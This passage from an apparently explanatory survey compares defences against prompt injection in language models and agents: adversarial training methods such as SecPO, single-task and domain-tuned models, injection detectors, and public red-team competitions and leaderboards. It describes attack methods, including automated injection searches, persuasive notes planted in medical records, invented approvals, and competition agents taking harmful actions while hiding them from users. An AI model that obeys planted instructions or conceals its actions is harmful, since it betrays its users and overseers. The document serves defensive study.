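Adversarial training can also bring little or no benefit. Chen and colleagues tried a version that requires less computation because it adjusts the numbers representing a few added words in the model instead of searching for wording. All six variants did worse against static attacks than plain training on templates, with attack success rates of 2.2 to 7.0% compared with 1.8%. One variant scored only 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 46.5% for the undefended model. They also cite a reported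 gain of only about 1% on AgentDojo's static attacks for ARLAS, a method that trains against an attacker built by reinforcement learning. SecPO's results come from one well-made version of adversarial training, so they don't show what adversarial training does in general.

### Usefulness, agents and images

SecPO did not visibly reduce utility. Across six benchmarks of instruction-following, science and mathematics, Llama averaged 46.9% undefended and 47.5% with SecPO, and Qwen averaged 88.9% and 89.1%. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, Qwen rose from 89.7% to 90.7%.

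A model trained to ignore instructions in data might also stop acting on the data itself. AgentDyn tests for this with tasks in which the agent has to change its plan according to what it reads. In one, the user asked the agent to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and to buy a different pair if the rating was below 4.0. The SecPO-trained Qwen found a rating of 3.2 and ordered a better-rated pair within the budget. The model completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, the same share as the undefended model.

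SecPO's resistance carried over to agent tasks in AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTaP. DTaP, the most demanding of the fixed tests, has 1,838 cases with injections in tool descriptions, files and other parts of the agent's environment, sometimes several at once. In 123 cases with more than one injection in the tools, attacks succeeded 51.2% of the time against undefended Qwen, 33.3% against Meta-SecAlign and 3.3% against SecPO.

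DTaP also includes injections that closely resemble the user's request, which Gong and colleagues had identified as a weak point of Meta-SecAlign. In one case, the user asked for a diagnosis, and the injection was an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. The model trained with Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong diagnosis, while the one trained with SecPO gave the right one. Across 481 such cases, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the undefended model, 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% against SecPO. SecPO helps a lot here too, although these cases remain harder for it than the benchmark as a whole.

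The most surprising result is that SecPO withstood an image-based attack, even though all the training injections were text. Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that writes instructions onto a picture and revises them up to 1,600 times. Its goals were leaking private information, making a harmful tool call, and hijacking an agent running in OpenClaw, a widely used agent harness. Depending on the goal, the attack succeeded in 80 to 100% of cases against undefended Qwen and 77 to 100% against Meta-SecAlign, but it never succeeded against SecPO. The model's accuracy on questions about document images fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%.

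### What still gets through

The attacks that still beat SecPO tend to pass off an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, as described earlier. They also cost more to find than attacks on the other models. On AgentDojo, a successful Genetic attack took an average of 26 attempts and $0.88 against undefended Qwen, 109 attempts and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign, and 227 attempts and $34.90 against SecPO. The SecPO averages are based on only seven successes. Even if they are accurate, $35 would deter few criminals who expected to steal more than that.

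On the other hand, the tests favour the attacker in some ways. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's request and the surrounding data, and can see the model's response to each of 800 attempts. Someone planting text on a web page usually doesn't know what the next visitor will ask an agent to do. But the weights of the SecPO models are public, so an attacker could practise on a copy.

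Two limits matter more for anyone considering using such a model. First, untrusted text was labelled as untrusted in every test. A user who pastes a stranger's message into their own request removes that label, and SecPO is not guaranteed to work in that case. Second, Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, the private working that many models now write before answering, in both training and the main tests, so the results may not carry over to the same model with reasoning on.

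### The comparison with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Chen and colleagues also compared their SecPO Qwen with commercial models that are probably far larger. On the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios and with the same 800 attempts, the Genetic search succeeded against SecPO in 7, GPT-5.5 in 9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72. The difference between 7 and 9 is too small to rank SecPO and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than SecPO (93.8% compared with 90.7%).

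On DTaP the gap looks wider, at 7.6% for SecPO and 20.8% for GPT-5.5, but Qwen ran in the Qwen-Agent harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw. The 8.1% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from DTaP's creators, who ran it in Claude Code. Chen and colleagues also left out 160 Windows and macOS cases that they couldn't reproduce, so the Claude figure may cover a different set of cases. The differences in DTaP results therefore can't be attributed to the models, let alone to how their developers trained them.

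A newer model, Claude Opus 5.0, did better than all of these on DTaP, with 2.2%. But it finished fewer of the users' tasks under attack, 58.2% compared with 74.5% for SecPO.

The AgentDojo result suggests that, with the right training, an open model that can run on a single graphics card can resist this attack about as well as GPT-5.5. It doesn't show that specialised models beat general-purpose ones, because both models are general-purpose and were trained against injections.

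### Other training methods

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows that two defences can perform similarly against static attacks but very differently against adaptive ones. It shares three authors with SecPO and also starts from Qwen3.6-27B. The method gives feedback on each token of the model's answer instead of on the whole answer, which helps when an answer obeys both the user and the attacker. Each token's score is based on how likely the undefended model is to produce it when given the same input without the injection. Under the adaptive attack PISmith, the attack success rate was 97.9% for the undefended model, 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% for a reinforcement-learning method that scores whole answers, and 9.0% for SecOPD. On AgentDojo's static attacks, the rate was 4.7% for SecOPD and 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign.

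A model that resists one adaptive attack may not resist another. SecOPD reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack from 94.0% to 9.0%, but when Chen and colleagues attacked the same model with Genetic, they succeeded on 86.7% of examples. SecOPD had trained on simple injections, much like Meta-SecAlign. Retraining it on SecPO's stored attacks lowered the Genetic rate to 34.4% and the DTaP rate from 48.4% to 15.5%, so strong training attacks helped even with a different training method. SecPO might also fail against other attacks, though it has been tested against three adaptive attacks on SEP, with a highest attack success rate of 13.3%.

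Even the static scores for Meta-SecAlign differ between the two papers. On SEP with Qwen, Peng and colleagues report 28.9% and Chen and colleagues report 2.9%, although both count an example as a successful attack if any of six attacks works. Differences in judging or in the reasoning setting might explain this tenfold gap, but its size is a good reason to compare scores only within one study.

LocalAlign, the method that trains on wrong answers close to the right one, also improved on Meta-SecAlign. Gong and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, hand-designed attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% against LocalAlign. When the attacks were adapted to the defence, the rates were 56.0% and 9.0%. On InjecAgent, LocalAlign reduced the attack success rate to zero. The Qasper attacks involved no automated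 search, so these results provide little evidence of how LocalAlign would fare against 800 attempts by Genetic.

Models that reason before answering are harder to train on their full output, which can include hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning per example. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, avoid this by training on the model's internal activity. They adjust the model so that its activity on a prompt with an injection matches the original model's activity on the same prompt without one. They compare activity only at the last few tokens before the model begins to reason, typically about six.

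Shah and colleagues tested activation training on five reasoning models and compared it with output training, which trains the model to reproduce its clean output, including its reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training did much better against static attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for activation training. But output training did worse when they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. The attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training.

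Neither method worked in every case. On Gemma-4-E4B, both cut the success rate of static attacks to nearly zero, but the adaptive attacker still got past both. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training resisted the attacker better, but the model became much worse at its ordinary tasks. The adaptive attacker had only one simple goal, getting the model to print a set phrase, so these results don't directly show how robust agents with access to email or files would be.

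### Does size help?

In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues found that model size made little or no difference to robustness without an explicit defence, but that larger models gained more from adversarial training.

Later results also indicate that size alone offers little protection. In the SecPO study, the Genetic search broke both undefended models on every SEP example, although Qwen has more than three times as many parameters as Llama. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attacks on undefended Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 100% of scenarios. The same was true of Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, according to figures that Chen and colleagues took from the published version of that study.

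It is less clear whether larger models still gain more from adversarial training. After SecPO, Genetic succeeded about equally often against the 8-billion-parameter Llama (12.3%) and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen (13.3%), while PISmith succeeded more often against Llama (7.0%) than against Qwen (1.8%). With the strong attacks and the old loss, Genetic succeeded 29.2% of the time against Llama and 60.9% against Qwen, the opposite of what one would expect from the 2024 finding. But the two models come from different families, and Qwen trained only on attacks found against Llama. Either could explain the difference. A proper test would require running the full adversarial training on small and large models from one family, which would be expensive.

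## Models built for one task, tuned for one field, or trained only to detect injections

SecPO and similar methods start with a model that follows instructions and train it to ignore certain ones. A developer could instead start with a model that was never trained to follow instructions and train it for a single task.

### Single-task models

Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, did this for applications whose request never changes, such as a shop's website that summarises product reviews. An ordinary application of this kind joins a fixed prompt P to some new data D and sends both to a general-purpose model M, which computes M(P + D). Jatmo replaces M with a model F that can do only the task in P, so the application computes F(D). The developer makes F in three steps:

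1. Collect typical inputs for the task.
2. Send each one, along with the prompt, to a general-purpose "teacher" model and save its answer. The teacher may be easy to inject, but it sees only clean inputs.
3. Train a base model to produce the saved answers from the inputs alone.

The prompt appears neither in F's training nor in its input, so F gets no practice in finding an instruction and carrying it out.

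Piet and colleagues built a separate model for each of seven tasks, including translation, code summarisation and spotting toxic comments. They started from davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, and needed no more than 400 examples per task. Output quality stayed within 2% of that of the teacher model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also graded the translations and summaries. They then tested 13 injections per task, each an instruction to print "HACKED", inserted at the start, middle or end of each test input. The best injection for each task and position succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and less than 0.5% of the time against the single-task models.

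Piet and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the output contained nothing but "HACKED". When they read the 3,900 outputs for one task, they found only four partial successes that this strict rule had missed. The choice of attacks is a bigger concern. Ten of the 13 injections came from a public hacking competition, and they had picked the ones that worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Nobody had tried to find injections that worked on a Jatmo model.

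In December 2025, Suri and McCrae made a more serious attempt with HOUYI, a program that assembles injections from parts and varies them. Each attack consists of the ordinary task text, a separator that makes the task look finished, and the planted instruction. Suri and McCrae replaced HOUYI's automatic rewriting with a stock of rewordings made with ChatGPT. These attacks were more varied than the 2023 ones but probably weaker than a search that refines each injection over 800 attempts. They tried 72 injections to make the model add the word "pwned" to the end of the summary and 72 to make it reveal the current date. They targeted GPT-3.5-Turbo and three base models, all trained on the same examples to summarise reviews.

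| Model | Starting point | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) | Added the word | Revealed the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Base model | 0.29 | 10 of 72 (14%) | 4 of 72 (6%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Base model | 0.33 | 12 of 72 (17%) | 4 of 72 (6%) |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | Base model | 0.43 | 19 of 72 (26%) | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Instruction-following model | 0.88 | 72 of 72 (100%) | 72 of 72 (100%) |

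The last row is the most useful for anyone buying a specialised model. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same narrow training as the other models and still followed every injected instruction. Piet and colleagues had predicted this in 2023, because training a model on one task wouldn't remove its existing ability to interpret many kinds of request. So any protection Jatmo offers comes from starting with a base model. A company that tunes a chat model to summarise reviews has a specialised model in the everyday sense, but it shouldn't expect the tuning to protect against injections.

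Starting with a base model didn't give full protection either. Suri and McCrae blame the web text that base models learn from, which is full of tutorials and programming questions where an instruction is followed by its result. A model that has learned to continue such pages can obey an instruction just by predicting what usually comes next. Commands such as "append" and "rewrite" sometimes worked for this reason, and so did injections that mixed languages. When an injection mentioned programming, the models often dropped the reviews and wrote code.

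Suri and McCrae also found that the better summarisers were easier to hijack. The three Jatmo-style models fit this finding, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen best at summarising and worst at resisting injections. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the larger Llama was less vulnerable than Qwen. But three models are very few, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality score of 0.88 is a poor fourth data point because ROUGE-L measures overlap with reference summaries, which GPT-3.5 had written. The original Jatmo models are a partial counterexample, since they matched their teacher's quality and resisted nearly all attacks, although those attacks were weaker.

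The baseline also limits the comparison, because GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model and very easy to inject. GPT-5.5 withstood a much more persistent attack in most of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, so beating GPT-3.5-Turbo is weak evidence of how a single-task model would compare with a current general-purpose one.

A single-task model can do only its one task, so each new prompt needs a new model. This rules out chatbots, where users write a different prompt every time, and most agents, which have to take varied requests and decide on their next step from what they have just read. The restriction matters less for an application with a fixed prompt. Piet and colleagues reached 96% of the teacher's quality with one real example and 800 generated by GPT-4, and a small single-task model can cost less to run than a large general one. The developer does need access to a base model, and Piet and colleagues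 complained in 2023 that providers were increasingly offering only instruction-tuned ones.

Jatmo also does not protect against false content. If a competitor posts a review falsely claiming that a hairdryer caught fire, a faithful summariser will repeat the claim.

### Models tuned on cybersecurity text

A domain-tuned model still follows instructions of every kind, so it has none of Jatmo's protection. It may even be more vulnerable than before, because tuning on a new field can undo some of its safety training.

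ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, compared four open models before and after tuning them on 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses about malware, phishing and other attacks. The responses explained how to carry out the attacks in steps and pseudo-code, but contained no working malicious code. The researchers used garak, an open-source testing tool from Nvidia, to measure how often each model failed prompt-injection tests. They also tuned a third version of each model on the same data with safety warnings added.

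| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on the original data | Tuned on the data with safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

These are averages over five runs, and the increase is too large and consistent to be chance. An earlier study, *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), used the same data on seven models with a different testing tool. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is best.

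It is less clear that the models lost resistance to injection in particular. Garak's category includes injections that override a task, instructions in disguised encodings and well-known jailbreaks that tell the model to act as an unrestricted AI, and ElZemity and colleagues report a single failure rate for all of them. Failures also rose by a similar amount in the six other categories they tested, which range from leaking private information to spreading falsehoods. A general loss of caution is hardly surprising, because these models were rewarded in training for explaining how to attack people, unlike a model that a bank tunes on its own loan documents.

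In *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) tuned six small models on much milder data, either 850 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity from one collection or 116 from another. Accuracy on new questions rose from about 70% to between 97 and 99%. The average attack success rate also rose, from 52% to 76% with the larger set and 84% with the smaller one.

Gungor and colleagues tested jailbreaks, although they call the attacks direct prompt injection. GPT-3.5 wrote 50 or 100 prompts asking for help with cybercrime and judged whether the answers were harmful, and no third party planted any instructions. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their weights at lower precision, without any tuning, Llama's attack success rate rose from 5% to 80% and Qwen's from 5% to 76%. Compression doesn't usually change a model's behaviour that much, so another part of the set-up,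 such as the formatting of the prompts, may also have changed. If so, the figures for the tuned models may be affected too.

The study also included Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Before any further tuning, attacks succeeded against it 75% of the time, compared with 5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gungor and colleagues advise caution with domain-tuned models, but this gap probably comes from a difference in safety training rather than from the cybersecurity text. The technical report they cite for Foundation-Sec describes a base model, which probably never had the safety training that Meta gave to the Instruct version of Llama.

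### Why harmless tuning can weaken a model

Domain tuning adjusts the same weights as safety training, but it rewards the model only for good answers to the new examples. If a change to the weights improves those answers but makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, nothing in domain tuning penalises that change.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples removed most of the safety training from Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although developers use thousands or millions of examples for that training. Harmless data has a similar but weaker effect. In its review of this research, *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) notes that ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals, and that a few harmless-looking examples cause much more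 of the damage than the rest. A developer therefore can't find the damaging examples just by reading the data.

*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) studied tuning on harmless medical, coding and science data, and found that changing only the format of the answers could make the tuned model safer or less safe. Part of the explanation was the identity that the data gave the model. Examples that matched the assistant role from its safety training strengthened its refusals, which did not always carry over when other examples gave it a new role. Training settings may also matter. *Optimization-Induced Safety Degradation*, a summary in Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue, reports that large weight updates and small batches make a model more likely to lose its safety training.

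Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* reports that fine-tuned models were more than three times as susceptible to jailbreak instructions as the originals. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its finding agrees with the academic work.

All of this concerns jailbreaks, but resistance to injection may wear away in the same way, since the model also learns it late in training. A typical domain dataset consists of questions and good answers, with no case where the right response is to ignore part of the input. If anything, it gives the model more practice at following instructions in the text. This argument is plausible and fits ElZemity and colleagues' results, but their test mixes jailbreaks with injections. None of these studies measured how much resistance remains when a model with strong injection training, such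 as the SecPO version of Qwen, is then tuned on medical or legal data. Most buyers want to know this, and the experiment would be cheap to run.

### Whether safety examples restore the loss

ElZemity and colleagues got encouraging results by having DeepSeek-R1 rewrite every training pair to include a warning about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. They chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because the commercial models they tried refused to handle the material. Models tuned on the rewritten data failed 4.2 to 6.3% of the prompt-injection tests, slightly less than before any tuning. On misinformation, all four models still did a little worse than before tuning, with Mistral's failure rate rising from 16.0% to 20.8%.

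I'd expect this to help more with jailbreaks than with injections of the sort that threaten an office assistant.

The rewritten data trains a model to be cautious about dangerous subjects. An injected request for sales figures isn't dangerous in itself, so the warnings don't train the model to treat requests differently depending on who wrote them. Training on injections after the domain tuning, rather than before it, addresses that problem more directly.

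### Models tuned on medical text

Medicine has better tests, but no clean comparison of models before and after medical tuning. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, of which 644 contain a direct injection and 582 contain an indirect one in a retrieved document, such as a fake update to a clinical guideline. They tested seven general-purpose models and six medical ones, including MedGemma, Meditron and BioMistral. None of the medical models was tuned from any of the seven general-purpose models, so a difference between the groups could just as easily come from the models' age, size or original developer as from medical tuning.

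The scoring is also uncertain. Another language model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and 27% of its ratings for the attacked cases were in an unusable format. Lee and colleagues counted these as harmful in their main figures, a cautious choice that can inflate the harm rates. They also used two other judge models to repeat the ranking of models by severe harm under indirect injection, and the correlation with the original ranking was 0.86 for one judge but only 0.46 for the other.

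Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, studied what an injection can look like in a patient's record, where it need not be an instruction. They took 591 questions from American medical licensing exams and added a passage to each that argued for a wrong answer. Two of the eight attack types used instructions, and the other six used persuasion, such as a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on the wrong answer. In a case involving a newborn exposed to HIV, such a note changed the model's recommendation from preventive medicine to simple reassurance. The researchers measured how often an attack changed a correct answer to the one the attacker wanted.

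These attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B and 48.9% against Meta-SecAlign, the version of Llama trained to ignore injections. Without an attack, Meta-SecAlign answered fewer questions correctly, 76.5% compared with 83.2%. In a system where several copies of the model discuss each case, the attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time with Llama and 54.7% with Meta-SecAlign, and accuracy without an attack was 81.4% with Llama and 61.9% with Meta-SecAlign. The training had cut the success rate of static attacks to a few per cent on general benchmarks, but it helped little here, probably because Meta-SecAlign learned to ignore planted requests and most of these passages don't request anything.

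Sakib and colleagues also tested their defence on MedGemma-27B, a Gemma 3 model that Google trained further on medical data, and found that the defence still worked. They didn't test the original Gemma 3 alongside it, so the experiment doesn't show whether medical tuning made the model more or less vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Detectors compared with general-purpose models

An injection detector can miss an attack or flag harmless text. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a single score can be misleading.

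Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, measured missed attacks and false alarms for general-purpose models used as detectors in two arrangements. In the simpler one, a single model reads a text and decides whether it is an injection. In CourtGuard, one copy of the model argues that the text is an attack, another argues that it is harmless, and a third gives the verdict. They measured missed attacks on 5,000 emails from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant, and false alarms on 330 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection full of words that often appear in injections.

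| Model | One model: missed | One model: false alarms | CourtGuard: missed | CourtGuard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 42% | 26% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 40% | 9% | 85% | 5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 83% | 1% | 74% | 1% |

Gemma caught nearly every attack but also flagged two in five harmless prompts. Phi raised few false alarms, mainly because it rarely flagged any prompt. Being given both sides of the argument made Gemma and Llama less likely to flag prompts, and Llama then missed most of the attacks. Wu and Maslowski had adjusted the wording of their prompts for Gemma and reused it for the others, which may have disadvantaged Llama and Phi. The models are also small, chosen to run on a local computer, and a leading commercial model would probably do better.

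The comparison with purpose-built detectors is weaker because Wu and Maslowski took the detectors' scores from other papers. On NotInject, Llama and Phi raised fewer false alarms than Meta's PromptGuard, Lakera Guard and InjecGuard, the last of which was designed specifically to avoid false alarms. But NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that approved everything would get a perfect score.

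On a second benchmark, which mixes harmless prompts with jailbreaks, a small detector called Sentinel scored 97.6% and one from Protect AI scored 65.2%. Llama and Phi each classified about 76% of the prompts correctly when working alone. On the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, Llama got 66.5% and Phi 52.9%. Wu and Maslowski don't say whether the published detector scores are accuracy or F1, and Phi beats Protect AI's detector only if they are accuracy. Sentinel's score is weaker evidence because its maker, Qualifire, also created the benchmark. The same is true of Lakera Guard's 92.5% on another test, which Lakera wrote. Wu and Maslowski had less at stake commercially, since they worked on a research fellowship and published their code, but they were promoting their own method.

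Purpose-built detectors have a clearer advantage in speed. Sentinel takes about 0.02 seconds per text, while a general-purpose model running on a local computer can take several seconds.

#### Unfamiliar attacks

A detector's score can depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the examples it learned from. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, who work for TrendAI, a company that sells injection detection, present a classifier in *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*. It counts the words in a prompt, compresses the counts to three numbers and then to two, and separates attacks from harmless prompts with a straight line. Its F1 score was about 0.96. They suggest that attacks may really differ from harmless text in some simple way, or that the attacks in their dataset, which all came from one earlier study, may have been too much alike. They warn that the result may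 not carry over to attacks on other applications.

The second explanation seems more likely, given how badly detectors have done elsewhere. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adaptive attackers got past all four detectors in most scenarios. Sakib and colleagues' medical notes weren't adapted to the detectors, but they were unlike the attacks detectors usually learn from. The table shows how often these notes changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice when a single model answered.

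| Defence | What does the checking | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Purpose-built detector | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| DataSentinel | Purpose-built detector | 18.7% | 29.0% |
| PromptArmor | General-purpose model told to find and remove injections | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Sakib and colleagues' defence | General-purpose model told to check claims against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 5.6% |

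The general-purpose model did better than both purpose-built detectors. It also let the system still answer the question, whereas the system gave no answer when either detector flagged a record. False alarms don't seem to explain the difference, because accuracy on clean records was unchanged with the two detectors and changed by less than one percentage point with PromptArmor.

Even PromptArmor missed many of the persuasive notes, probably because it was looking for injections and the notes read like ordinary medical opinion. Sakib and colleagues therefore designed a defence that first separates a record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgements support the system's answer, a model checks each of them against the findings alone. The defence deletes the judgements that fail and has the system answer again.

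This works because a model misled by an injected note can often reject it when asked to compare it with the patient's findings. The same model did so in 84 to 89% of the cases where the injection had succeeded. The defence was less effective on free-text recommendations, where it lowered the share of harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%, depending on the system. It also relies on findings that the attacker hasn't altered, because an attacker who could forge a test result as well as an opinion would give the checker false evidence.

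## Tests that compare many models

Most buyers have to choose between finished models from different companies. Outsiders can't compare these models before and after training, so testers run the same attacks on many models and compare the results. This can show that a set of attacks succeeded more often against one model than another, but not why, because commercial models differ in many ways besides their training against injections.

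Companies could settle some of this by publishing how they train their models, but they mostly keep it secret. Chen and colleagues point out in the Meta-SecAlign paper that the code and data behind OpenAI's and Google's defences aren't available, so other researchers can't reproduce those defences for a like-for-like comparison.

### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

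In each scenario, an agent was partway through an honest user's task, and the participant could add text in one place, such as the body of an email. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the action from the user. For example, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

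The organisers hid the models' names and asked companies to switch off their safeguards, so the competition compared models rather than products. The organisers also switched off reasoning for all but three models.

Participants broke all 13 models at least once. They succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, participants made about 12,000 attempts against it and broke it at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios (35%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario tested on those models.

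The secrecy rule also widens the gap between the best and worst models, because a model that took the harmful action and told the user counted as having resisted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 took it in roughly 2% of attempts and hid it in about a quarter of those cases. Gemini's official failure rate was 17 times that of Opus, but it took the action only about eight times as often.

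Participants chose which models to attack, so the effort was uneven, although most models had 130 to 160 attackers. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but participants couldn't have favoured Claude without knowing which model it was. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) uses the results to advertise the company's testing and monitoring tools.

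In an earlier Gray Swan competition with 22 models and 44 scenarios, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The later drop to 3.2% doesn't measure progress, because the scenarios, models and rules all changed.

### Attacks that carry over

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They reran these 2,679 attacks once each on the original 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use scenarios for models that can't read images. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Almost none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

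An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore has good reason to practise on the most resistant one. The evidence for this is somewhat limited, because the sample included only 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus.

The rerun also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the worst in the competition, but in the rerun Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse than Gemini (45%). Opus 4.5 was still the best, at 2.5%. Most of the sampled attacks had come from the weaker models, which probably helped the stronger ones.

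Some attacks worked in new settings with hardly any changes. One group of nearly identical injections, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

For specialised models, it also matters whether attacks carry over from one field to another. The AgentBeats competition, run by the cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, provides some evidence. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes how 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent. Every agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, so the contest didn't compare models. The organisers sorted 1,433 winning attacks into ten groups by the kind of argument each attack used. The attacks came from 21 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen in advance.

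Four of the groups worked across several scenarios and contained 46% of the winning attacks. In one of these groups, the attacker invented a prior approval, which worked against both an agent that approved expenses and an agent that reordered industrial supplies. The other six groups each worked mainly in one scenario, so some attacks depend on the scenario.

The team rankings support the same conclusion. One team's attacker identified the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack for it. That team fell at least 13 places on the unseen scenarios, while a team that used a general set of tactics rose at least 13. This suggests that attackers may not need to know much about finance or medicine to succeed against a model tuned for either field.

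### FrontierBreach

A more recent comparison, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* (November 2026), covers many of the models that companies were using at the time. It tests 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor adapted attacks that its researchers had found in real products and planted them in these tasks. The attackers' goals included stealing data and deploying ransomware. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before it acts.

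| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 30.0% | ±6.5 |
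| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% | ±6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 36.2% | ±6.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 37.1% | ±6.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 38.6% | ±6.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
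| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The leaderboard labels these scores "k=5", which by the usual convention means ASR@5. All 22 scores correspond to whole numbers out of 210, from 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 192 for Grok 4.5, so PromptArmor probably used 210 cases. It may instead have pooled five attempts at each of 42 cases. If so, the margins of error are too narrow, because attempts at the same case tend to succeed or fail together.

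Even if the margins are right, they are too wide to rank models with similar results. The two Gemini 4 models differ by only four successes. The ten models from Inkling 2 Small to the original Inkling lie within nine percentage points of one another, so their order means little. The differences between the three groups (the top five models, these ten and the bottom two) are much too large to be chance.

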